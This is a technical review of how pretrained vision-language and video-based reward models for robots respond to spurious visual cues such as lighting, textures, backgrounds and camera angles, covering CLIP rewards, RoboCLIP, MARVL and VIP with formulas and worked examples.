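# Spurious visual cues in pretrained vision-language and video-based reward models for robots

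## What is a pretrained visual reward, and when is a cue spurious?

A pretrained visual reward is a score for a robot's behaviour, produced by a model that looks at camera images and, in most cases, reads an instruction. Engineers use such scores to train robots by trial and error. Suppose a robot is instructed to put a cup on a plate. While the gripper hovers over the table holding the cup, the sun comes out and the score rises, even though neither the cup nor the plate has moved. If the robot learns from that score, it is rewarded for hovering.

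A reward model is a function that scores behaviour. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) heavily altered the lighting in videos of expert robot executions without changing the robot's actions. The rewards from three existing methods changed by 30 to 50 percent on simulated videos and by 10 to 30 percent on real ones. Lighting is a spurious cue here, an image feature that affects the score although it has no bearing on whether the robot has fulfilled the instruction.

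### Why robots need learned rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the learned controller that maps what the robot observes to its actions. The robot acts and receives a number, the reward, either at every step or once at the end of an attempt. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the attempt. Later rewards usually count slightly less, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Engineers use the reward to specify the task, but the algorithm optimizes the reward even where it differs from what they intended.

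Writing a reward is fairly easy in a simulator, because the program already has the position of each object, such as a cup. On a real robot, somebody has to measure it. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier projects had installed: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. With this approach, a new task requires new instruments. Other projects wrote a separate set of rules for each task to compute the reward from pixels. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls many of these solutions "manual and tedious".

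People could label the images instead, but a single training run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states. Labelling whole attempts takes less work, and robotics groups still do it, but *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person must then stay with the robot for as long as it is learning. A model already trained on images and language seems to offer a way to avoid this labelling.

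### Three ways to compute the score

The simplest pretrained reward is a similarity reward. One network turns the camera image into a vector, its embedding, and another does the same for a text description of the goal, such as "a cup on a plate". The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or a number computed from it. The embeddings usually come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The goal can also be a picture or a demonstration video. The method works zero-shot, meaning it needs no training on examples of the task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress. That seems right, since CLIP wasn't trained to judge how far along a task is.

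Video-based reward models learn from recordings of people or robots at work. VIP learns an embedding in which the distance to a goal image reflects how hard the goal still is to reach. VIPER trains a video-prediction model on expert recordings and rewards the robot for frames that the model assigns a high likelihood. Diffusion Reward bases its reward on the uncertainty of a video-generating model. ReWiND is a progress estimator, a model that estimates how far along the task is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training data include expert videos that run partly backwards, so its training includes falling as well as rising scores.

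The newest group uses vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images or video together with text, as graders. Some need only a prompt. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro thirty frames of a robot video and asked for a completion percentage for each. They had to shuffle the frames first, because when the frames were in order, the percentages tended to climb steadily whatever the video showed. Other VLMs are trained specifically for grading. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs on 45,000 scored robot episodes to grade each attempt from 1 to 5. Robometer, another large model from 2026, returns a progress value, a success probability and a preference between two attempts.

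These groups overlap. LIV, for example, scores an image by its embedding distance to a goal text or picture, but its embedding comes from further training on human videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them by what the output indicates, such as whether the task is done or which of two attempts is better. Sorting by computation is also useful because it shows where an irrelevant feature can affect the reward. A similarity score compares the whole picture, including the kitchen wallpaper, with the goal, and a likelihood also covers the whole frame. A VLM could in principle check the cup and ignore the wallpaper, but a score alone doesn't show whether it did.

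### Two tests for a spurious cue

In work on text classifiers, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change the predicted sentiment. Formally, let f be the predictor, X the input and Z the factor that should not matter. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) with probability one.

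For a robot, f is the reward model, X is the image or video, and Z might be the lighting. In the invariance test, we change the appearance, keep the task state the same, and check whether the score changes. The task state is the set of physical facts that determine how far the robot has fulfilled the instruction.

Several robotics papers from 2026 rely on this reasoning, partly to make training data. *RoHIL* (2026) generates four relit versions of each recorded robot trajectory and keeps the original actions, rewards and end-of-attempt labels, because relighting the video does not change what the arm did. *SAFECAST* (2026) applies the idea to a failure detector by putting white marble on a simulated tabletop, or dimming and tinting the lights, while leaving the objects, the instruction and the simulator's success condition unchanged. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) edits the background, adds or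 removes bystander objects, or hides part of the scene, and gives the edited image the same progress value as the original.

The edit must change only the cue being tested, or the test means little. For this reason, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* forbids adding objects next to the gripper or the target. Occlusion is a harder case because an object in front of the camera hides evidence about the task state without changing that state. Liang and colleagues would want a model to abstain or become less certain when the decisive part of the scene is out of view. A drop in score when a box blocks the cup may therefore reflect reasonable doubt rather than a spurious response.

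A model that gives every image the same score passes an invariance test but is useless. The invariance test therefore needs a sensitivity test alongside it, which changes the task state while keeping the appearance as similar as possible and checks whether the score changes. The difficult inputs are lookalike states, which resemble the goal in the image but do not fulfil the instruction. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that must wipe away a stain but sweeps a rag across the table and stops with the stain still there. A score that follows motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos still goes up. Their benchmark compares attempts like this with successful ones and requires only that the successful attempt score higher, so the same test works for models with different scales.

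Li and colleagues also look for both properties, but they check sensitivity by shuffling the frames of expert videos. This measures sensitivity to the order of the frames more than to the state of the objects.

An invented example shows how the two tests come apart. Three models score four images of the cup and the plate:

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate, usual background | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
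| Cup on plate, unusual background | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cup beside plate, usual background | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cup beside plate, unusual background | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Model A passes the sensitivity test because it scores the cup on the plate 0.30 higher than the cup beside it on either background. It fails the invariance test because changing only the background shifts the score by 0.40, so a failure in the familiar kitchen (0.60) scores higher than a success in the strange one (0.50). Model B passes the invariance test but fails the sensitivity test, perhaps because it only detects that a cup and a plate are in the picture. An engineer who tested only new backgrounds would report Model B as completely robust, even though only Model C is useful as a reward in both kitchens.

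In the example, Model A's shift of 0.40 is serious because the gap between its rewards for success and failure is only 0.30. The same shift would do much less harm if the gap were 0.80. A figure such as "the reward moved by 30 percent" is therefore hard to judge without knowing that model's gap.

### The instruction decides what is irrelevant

Whether a visual cue is spurious depends on the task. The colour of a drawer is irrelevant to "open the drawer", but a robot told to "stack the red cube" needs colour to identify the right cube. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of each type. In one, the robot must pull out the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. In the other, it must stack a bright red cube while a decoy, either blue or a slightly different red, stands nearby. A reward model that ignored colour would be more reliable in a repainted kitchen,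 but it could not reliably judge the cube task.

Zhang and colleagues note that an observation of a whole scene can represent different amounts of progress under different tasks. For example, a cup on a plate completes one instruction but barely begins "set the table". Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious in each application.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help judge which parts of the state are relevant to an instruction. In the paper, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. Given "Stay away from the laptop", the language model should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the reward function r if its output changes when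 an irrelevant number does. The penalty is the sum of (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| over the numbers j and the states s, where ℓ is the instruction, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise on number j, and mⱼ is 1 if that number matters and 0 if it does not. This trains the reward function to pass the invariance test, with a new list of nuisances for each instruction.

In an image, the cup's colour, its position and the light falling on it all reach the model through the same pixels, rather than as a list of separate features. The instruction can also be vague. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a user who says only "Stay away", which leaves it unclear whether to avoid the table, the laptop or the person.

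### Why a reward is harder to get right than a classifier

Unlike a typical photo classifier, a reward model influences the images it is later given. The policy changes in response to the scores, and the changed policy produces the next images. Singh and colleagues explain the danger of using a classifier that labels images as success or failure. The policy can reach states that are unlike anything in the classifier's training data and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes, and the algorithm then rewards the policy for reaching them.

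This makes false positives, high scores for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, more worrying than missed successes. A missed success wastes a good attempt, but a false positive teaches the policy to pursue the wrong behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore had the robot periodically show a person the unlabelled state with the highest predicted chance of success and ask whether it was a success. On the physical robot, 25 to 75 such questions per run were enough. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, the more obvious choice, did not work very well.

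Whether the policy can affect the cue also matters. A robot has no control over daylight, so changes in daylight mostly add noise by rewarding whatever the arm was doing at the time. But the robot can move its arm between the camera and the cup, or push another object into view. If either action raises the score, the policy has a fair chance of finding it through trial and error.

How accurate a reward model must be depends on how it is used. Picking the best of ten finished attempts only requires ranking those ten correctly. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate as the optimization pressure on it increases, and training a policy directly applies the most pressure. In Luo and colleagues' account, optimization shifts a policy toward outcomes that score higher than the alternatives, whether or not those outcomes fulfil the instruction.

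### Three measures

Papers on reward models mostly report one of three numbers, and each can look good while a spurious cue is at work.

Value-order correlation (VOC), introduced by Ma and colleagues, is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames in a successful video. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that every later frame scores higher than the one before. It needs no labels beyond the knowledge that the video shows a success, which explains its popularity. But VOC does not change if dimming the whole video lowers every score by 0.3. Liang and colleagues tested a control that ignores the images and uses only the time, and it got a perfect 1.000. They also use ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation, so VOC figures from different papers are not always comparable.

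Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one, (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ| over N episodes. On the 1-to-5 scale of Lee and colleagues, an MAE below 1 means that the model's grades are off by less than one point on average. This average can hide rare, large errors. If one episode in twenty is a complete failure that the model grades 5 instead of 1, those episodes add only 0.2 to the MAE.

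AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every success outscores every failure. In the invented table, Model A's AUROC is 0.75 over all four images but 1 over only those with the usual background.

AUROC also depends on the mix of failures in the test set. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of .850 for Robometer over all failures. It was .539, close to chance, for wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. The higher figure comes mostly from attempts that made almost no progress, which are easy to tell from successes.

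## How do image–text similarity rewards respond to textures, backgrounds and viewpoints?

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map into the same vector space. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images and their captions. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of image–caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image moves closer to its own caption and away from the others. If zᵢ is the embedding of image i and t₁, t₂, … are the embeddings of the captions in the batch, the loss for that image is

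−log [ exp(zᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·tₖ/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Engineers call this contrastive training.

Anything that helps match images with captions lowers the contrastive loss. Photos of polar bears usually contain snow, so the snow helps to pick out the right caption, as the bear does. The loss does not penalise the use of snow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue from theory that training with this loss protects against such cues no better than ordinary supervised training. They also fine-tuned CLIP models on data with artificial spurious cues, and the results agreed with the theory.

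The image encoder then compresses the whole image into one vector. The common transformer versions cut the image into patches and collect information from all of them at a single summary position. In one widely used small version, this vector has 512 numbers, which must represent the objects, their arrangement, the background, the drawing style and the camera angle. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) looks for the background information inside a larger CLIP model. It splits the weights of the last four layers into 4,096 directions, which off-the-shelf CLIP adds together. A language model rates how strongly each direction relates to background or location, and the method sets those rated 3 or more out of 5 to zero. This makes the model more robust to misleading backgrounds.

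For a text embedding g and an image embedding s, the cosine reward is

R(s) = g·s / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

An invented two-dimensional example shows how a matching background can earn a failure a higher reward than a success. The first coordinate represents "the cup is on the plate" and the second represents "this is a kitchen". The goal text, "a cup on a plate in a kitchen", has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A success in a bare laboratory has the embedding (1, 0), and a failure in a furnished kitchen, with the cup still on the counter, has the embedding (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The success scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the failure scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The failure scores higher because its background matches the words "in a kitchen". Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates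 without such clear meanings, but the reward is calculated in the same way.

### The same task with different textures

Most later work on CLIP rewards builds on *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023). Its method, VLM-RM, trains policies on the cosine reward without fine-tuning CLIP, using one sentence per task. The experiments include two direct comparisons of appearance.

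One experiment uses mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to reach the top of a hill. In the usual version, which is drawn very plainly, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but was so badly shaped on the way up that training failed. Rocamonde and colleagues made the task learnable by changing only how the environment was rendered. They added realistic textures to the hill and the car, so that the picture looked more like "a car at the peak of a mountain". With the textures and a correction described below, the reward roughly followed the slope of the hill, and the policies reached the top every time for most settings of the correction.

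The other comparison uses a simulated humanoid that has to kneel:

| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original, moves with the humanoid | 36% |
| More realistic | Original, moves with the humanoid | 91% |
| More realistic | Fixed, angled slightly down | 100% |

Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that the textures are critical and the camera matters less. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain because they did not test the new camera with the old textures. Also, the new textures had already raised success to 91 percent, so the new camera could add at most nine percentage points.

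This experiment compares policies, each trained from scratch in its own rendering, so it is not quite an invariance test. It shows that appearance affects what a robot learns from CLIP, but does not measure how much the score of a given kneeling pose changes when the floor is a different colour.

With the realistic textures and the new camera, the humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100 percent success: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. "Hands on hips" reached 64 percent, and "standing on one leg" and "arms crossed" stayed at 0. One author rated all the attempts, 100 per task, and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell "hands on hips" and "arms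 crossed" from ordinary standing, which would make standing a lookalike state for both. These poses differ from standing by only a few pixels of forearm, and the rest of the image already matches the text.

### Projecting out what the prompts do not mention

The correction is goal-baseline regularization. The engineer writes a second prompt that describes the scene without the goal. For kneeling, the goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be the two text embeddings and s the image embedding, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

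R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine reward. At α = 1 it removes everything in the image embedding that lies at right angles to the difference between the two prompts. The idea is that this difference captures the step from "a robot" to "a robot kneeling", and that the floor, the sky and the rendering style mostly lie in other directions. Rocamonde and colleagues admit that the direction may miss relevant information too, so they treat α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

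In the cup example, this method only turns a wrong ranking into a tie. If the baseline prompt is "a kitchen", with the embedding (0, 1), the success at (1, 0) projects to (1.2, 0.6), and at α = 1 its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The failure at (0, 1) already lies on the line, so its reward stays at 0.8. The projection can't do more because the goal text is so close to "a kitchen" in the embedding space that a picture of any kitchen scores well. A shorter goal prompt would help more here than the projection does.

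All eight humanoid success rates come from runs without goal-baseline regularization (α = 0). Rocamonde and colleagues tested regularization separately on the kneeling task, using the EPIC distance to compare the CLIP reward with human yes-or-no labels. For tasks of this kind, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between reward and label, so a lower distance means closer agreement. Regularization reduced the distance for every size of CLIP, and most for the small ones.

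The humanoid never learned to kneel with three smaller CLIP models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14), but it succeeded 100 percent of the time with ViT-bigG-14, the largest public model at the time. The EPIC distance improved smoothly with model size, so the jump from 0 to 100 percent reflects how good a reward the learning algorithm needs more than a sudden change in CLIP. These success rates come from only two training runs per model.

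Rocamonde and colleagues conclude from this that the method is "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough", but their own texture experiment counts against that. No smaller model could teach kneeling at all, so the 36 percent with the original textures presumably came from the largest CLIP model too, which would mean that textures still mattered at that size.

### What negative prompts can cancel

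Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, make the goal compete with other descriptions. They compute the similarity of the image to the goal text and to a set of negative prompts, and turn the results into a probability with a softmax:

p = exp(s·g/τ) / Σ exp(s·g′/τ)

The sum runs over the goal and all the negatives. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends as soon as the reward is 1.

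This cancels any change that affects all the prompts equally. Suppose dimming the lights lowers the image's similarity to every prompt by c. Then the numerator and every term of the sum are multiplied by exp(−c/τ), so p does not change, whereas the plain cosine reward would drop by c.

In the cup example, with τ = 0.1 and "a kitchen" at (0, 1) as the only negative, the success gets p = 0.998. The failure gets 0.119, because it resembles "a kitchen" more than it resembles the goal. The softmax ranks the two correctly, unlike the goal-baseline projection with the same two prompts. But this result depends on the choice of negative, because negative prompts can only cancel a background that they share with the goal prompt. If the negative instead describes the wrong task state without mentioning the kitchen, and has the embedding (−1, 0), both images get a p above 0.999, and the robot would receive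 the full reward for the failure.

Baumli and colleagues drew their negatives at random from the other goals in the same environment and kept them fixed throughout training. One environment was Playhouse, a simulated home in which an agent finds, lifts and places objects, and the other was an emulated Android phone on which it opens apps. Goals in the same house share its general look, so the effect of that look should cancel out between the goal and its negatives, but they did not test this by changing the house's appearance. The true reward rose together with the CLIP reward during training but stayed below it, so some false positives passed the threshold. Within their training budget, they saw no case in which the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept rising.

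In their experiments, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which tend to describe pictures rather than give orders. Larger encoders also helped, as with the humanoid: going from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate and the agents better. But neither environment contains a robot arm, and a yes-or-no reward gives a robot no credit for partial progress.

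### Comparing whole videos

A single image can't show whether a drawer is opening or closing, so *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a video of the whole attempt with a text or one demonstration video. Its encoder, S3D, was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday things, with descriptions. RoboCLIP samples 32 frames from each attempt, encodes them as one vector and takes the dot product with the vector of the text or demonstration. Unlike cosine similarity, this product isn't divided by the vectors' lengths. The robot receives it as a reward at the end of the attempt and gets zero at every earlier step.

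Sontakke and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on HowTo100M becomes invariant to camera angle, actor, background and lighting, because the clips vary in all of these. Their most relevant experiment uses demonstrations from outside the robot's environment: an animated hand pushing a red button, an animated hand opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. They trained policies on the matching tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Before any training on the true reward, these policies did two to three times as well as policies from two older imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL. Those methods had the advantage of access to the simulator's exact state, but they got only one demonstration and normally need many.

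These results show that the reward can still provide a useful signal when the demonstration looks very different from the robot's scene, but not that the score is invariant to appearance. The reward compares every attempt with the same cartoon, and all attempts take place in the same simulated scene. If the mismatch between cartoon and simulator lowers every attempt's score by about the same amount, it doesn't affect which attempt scores higher. Testing for invariance would require changing the simulated scene's colors and textures while the arm repeats the same movement, and RoboCLIP includes no such experiment.

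Some of its other results suggest that appearance does matter. The text prompt for closing a door in Meta-World was "robot closing black box", which describes how the object looks rather than the task. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen, Sontakke and colleagues attribute a lack of meaningful embeddings to a mismatch between the rendering and S3D's training clips, and they used a demonstration recorded in the same kitchen instead of text. Policies trained on such demonstrations also copied their mannerisms. One demonstration showed a sliding cabinet being opened with a wide circular swing, and the robot learned the swing. Another included a twirl of the wrist at a hinged cabinet, and the robot copied the twirl, missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge. The style of a movement can thus also be a spurious cue, and rewards that compare whole videos are especially vulnerable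 to it.

Sontakke and colleagues also replaced S3D with ordinary CLIP, applied only to the last image of each attempt, and the resulting policies did very poorly. They attribute this to the missing motion information, but CLIP was also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

Camera angle also affects video-based rewards. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use ViCLIP, another video–text model, to score simulated humanoids. They report that the score for the same behaviour changes with the camera angle, and that frontal views often score higher because the body is easier to see. To address this, they render the behaviour from four sides and use comparisons between these videos to learn a score that depends on the robot's physical state instead of the image. This method needs a simulator or another source of exact state.

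### Raw scores along correct movements

A reward meant to guide a robot step by step should rise as a correct execution moves toward the goal. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, tested this with CLIP on still frames from successful simulated runs in five tasks, taken at known stages of completion. They subtracted a penalty for resembling the first frame of the run. Because the background appears in every frame, the penalty should remove part of its contribution to the score. With the penalty, the score rose from one stage to the next in 72 percent of cases. In the other 28 percent, the robot made progress but the score did not rise. A slower method, in which a VLM first describes the image in words, reached 67 percent at best.

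In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted CLIP's reward over complete Meta-World runs in which an expert pressed a button from above. The reward jumped up and down, often falling as the arm approached the button. They then took images of five tasks from three cameras and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The points grouped by camera rather than by task, meaning that this CLIP model gave more similar embeddings to different tasks seen from the same angle than to the same task seen from different angles.

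The most direct invariance test in *MARVL* switches the camera at random every five steps while the expert continues the same movement. A sound reward should produce the same curve as with a single camera, but CLIP's raw reward fluctuated drastically with the switches. *MARVL* shows this as curves without a summary statistic, so the size of the jumps is hard to compare with the gap between success and failure.

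Zhou and colleagues repair the reward in two places, starting with a new image encoder. They take two copies of CLIP's encoder, one for the scene and one for the viewpoint, and add a small decoder that generates an image from the two outputs. During training, the decoder receives the scene code from one picture and the viewpoint code from another, and is trained to generate the first scene from the second viewpoint. It can do this reliably only if the scene code contains no information about the camera. Other loss terms pull together the scene codes of the same moment seen from different angles and keep them close to the matching text. The training set has only 500 images of random robot movements, with each scene rendered from several angles. After training, Zhou and colleagues discard the decoder and the viewpoint encoder.

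With this scene encoder, the reward curve stayed consistent through the camera switches, and the embeddings grouped by task. A policy trained with the full method reached high success rates from each of three camera positions. Zhou and colleagues then moved the method to Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different arm and rendering style, without retraining the encoder. Success rates stayed high, while a version with the original CLIP encoder got much worse. This is encouraging, but the arm, colours and scene all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which change the original encoder failed on. None of their tests changes the lighting, texture or background alone.

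The second repair is a projection similar to goal-baseline regularization, but its main direction comes from images instead of prompts. Let d be the embedding of a goal image minus the embedding of the starting image. Zhou and colleagues take the change in embedding from the starting image to the current one, keep the part along d, and multiply the part perpendicular to d by 1 − α. At α = 0.8, for example, the perpendicular part shrinks to a fifth of its length, so the ratio of signal energy to noise energy rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8)² = 25. They project the text embedding in a similar way, using the difference between the embeddings of a subtask prompt and the plain prompt "robot arm".

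Their analysis also explains why the raw score can fall while the robot is doing well. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the image vector. Clutter unrelated to the goal adds length without improving the match, so the score drops if the clutter grows faster than the progress. With the projection, scores rose steadily over expert movements.

The result depends on the assumption that movement along d means progress. A constant background cancels out because it appears in both the starting image and the goal image. But d also includes any other features that the goal image shares with a failure. For example, a cup held just above a plate looks a lot like a cup on a plate, so the projection would presumably give it most of the reward. The method also needs a goal image for every stage of the task. Zhou and colleagues collected these by hand, then showed that image-generating models can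 supply them, although this makes training more variable.

A repair's effect on the policy is separate from how much it smooths the reward curve. Training without the scene encoder consistently lowered performance, while training without the projection slowed learning but did not change final success rates.

### Evidence from photographs

All of these experiments took place in simulators or on an emulated phone. The evidence on real photographs comes from image classification, where the program picks the class name most similar to a photo. A background that lowers the similarity to every class name by the same amount doesn't change which name is picked, but it would lower a cosine reward. So a reward may change even on photos that CLIP classifies correctly. A constant offset does little harm when a robot always works in one room, because its successes and failures share the same background.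 Results on photographs therefore show which cues the encoder responds to, but they don't predict how much a robot's reward will change.

An early test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised water birds 88.3 percent of the time on water and 70.1 percent on land.

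Wang and colleagues built a harder test, CounterAnimal, from about 13,000 nature photos of 45 kinds of animal. For each animal they found one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. The photos were selected partly using this model's results, so its losses were bound to be large, and the results for other models are more informative. ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-2B dataset, the small model on which Zhou and colleagues built *MARVL*, fell from 72.9 percent accuracy on the easier backgrounds to 48.7 percent on the harder ones. ViT-bigG, the type used to teach the humanoid to kneel, fell from 87.6 to 77.0 percent. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data generally lost less, while more data of the same quality did not reliably help.

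Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that backgrounds explain these losses. Their method hides groups of image patches from the encoder and measures how far the similarity drops, which shows where the match comes from. A mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, mislabeled 32.1 percent of the easy CounterAnimal photos and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. But the background drove only 6.2 percent of the errors on the easy photos and 7.3 percent on the hard ones. These background-driven errors affected about 2.0 percent of all easy photos and 3.4 percent of all hard ones, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

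That probably understates the role of the background. When two animals score almost equally, the grass behind them can determine which one the model picks, even if most of the match comes from the fur, and the method would count that as an error about the animal. Agarwal and colleagues' own controlled experiment supports this reading. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each, and accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photos. The editor may have introduced flaws, but raters gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, according to the supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Concept Regions Matter*.

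Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the object and classified it without its background. This improved accuracy on every dataset they tried, including CounterAnimal, so the background probably influenced the original classifications. Choosing the right object to cut out remained difficult, and a robot that must put a cup on a plate would need to choose at least two.

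Agarwal and colleagues then varied the viewpoint and object size as well as the background, and tested 18 encoders. The table gives the accuracy of six of them. Its last column shows how the share of errors caused by the background changed when the objects appeared at other sizes.

| Encoder | New background | Also new viewpoint | Also new size | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
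| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 14.0% → 38.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.1% → 30.1% |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 23.6% → 50.7% |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 17.8% → 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO | 63.3% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 25.3% → 42.3% |
| DFN-5B ViT-H, high resolution | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% → 30.4% |

Newer and larger encoders are more accurate in every column, but they lose almost as many points as the old ones when the viewpoint changes. SigLIP 2, a recent alternative to CLIP, has a higher share of background-driven errors than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Switching to a newer encoder should therefore make a similarity reward better at recognising objects, but changes in background and viewpoint should still affect the reward.

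*From What to How* (2025) traces more than 220 CLIP failures to four causes: misleading objects or scenery, written text in the image, words with two meanings such as "crane", and compound names such as "Egyptian cat". Misleading scenery affected CLIP less than it affected simpler classifiers, but CLIP did much worse with written text and ambiguous words. Robot workspaces contain plenty of labels and packaging, so a printed word could plausibly raise a reward, though none of the robot experiments above tests this.

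The effect of object size may matter most for robots. An animal usually fills much of its photo, but a camera that shows a whole arm and a table leaves only a few pixels for the cup. This is closer to the condition in which the share of background-driven errors roughly doubled. *MARVL* reports one consistent observation from a simulated robot. In a pushing task where the table is almost empty apart from the arm, the similarity to every instruction stayed low, including the correct one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the bare scene, which gave the encoder little to connect with the words.

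## How do rewards learned from video respond to changes of appearance?

Video shows which parts of a scene change when somebody completes a task, information that was missing from CLIP's training on separate pictures. In a recording of a person putting a cup on a plate, the cup moves while the wallpaper stays the same, so the wallpaper is little help in estimating how far along the task is. Even if the wallpaper was not useful to a model during training, the model can still give a different score when somebody changes it, because nothing in the training required the two scores to match. How the score changes depends on the formula used to compute the reward.

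### Distance to a goal: VIP and LIV

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an image encoder, VIP, on about 72,000 short clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. An engineer specifies the task with a goal image g. If φ is the encoder, the reward for the step from image oₜ to the next image oₜ₊₁ is the amount by which the distance to the goal shrinks:

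R = ‖φ(oₜ) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(g)‖

During training, the last frame of a clip serves as the goal, and every earlier frame carries a penalty of 1. The encoder learns to make each frame's distance to the goal approximate the discounted number of remaining steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, with γ = 0.98. Ideally, a frame ten steps before the end would lie about 9.1 from the goal, and one fifty steps before the end about 31.8. Human videos are enough for training because the calculation doesn't involve the robot's actions.

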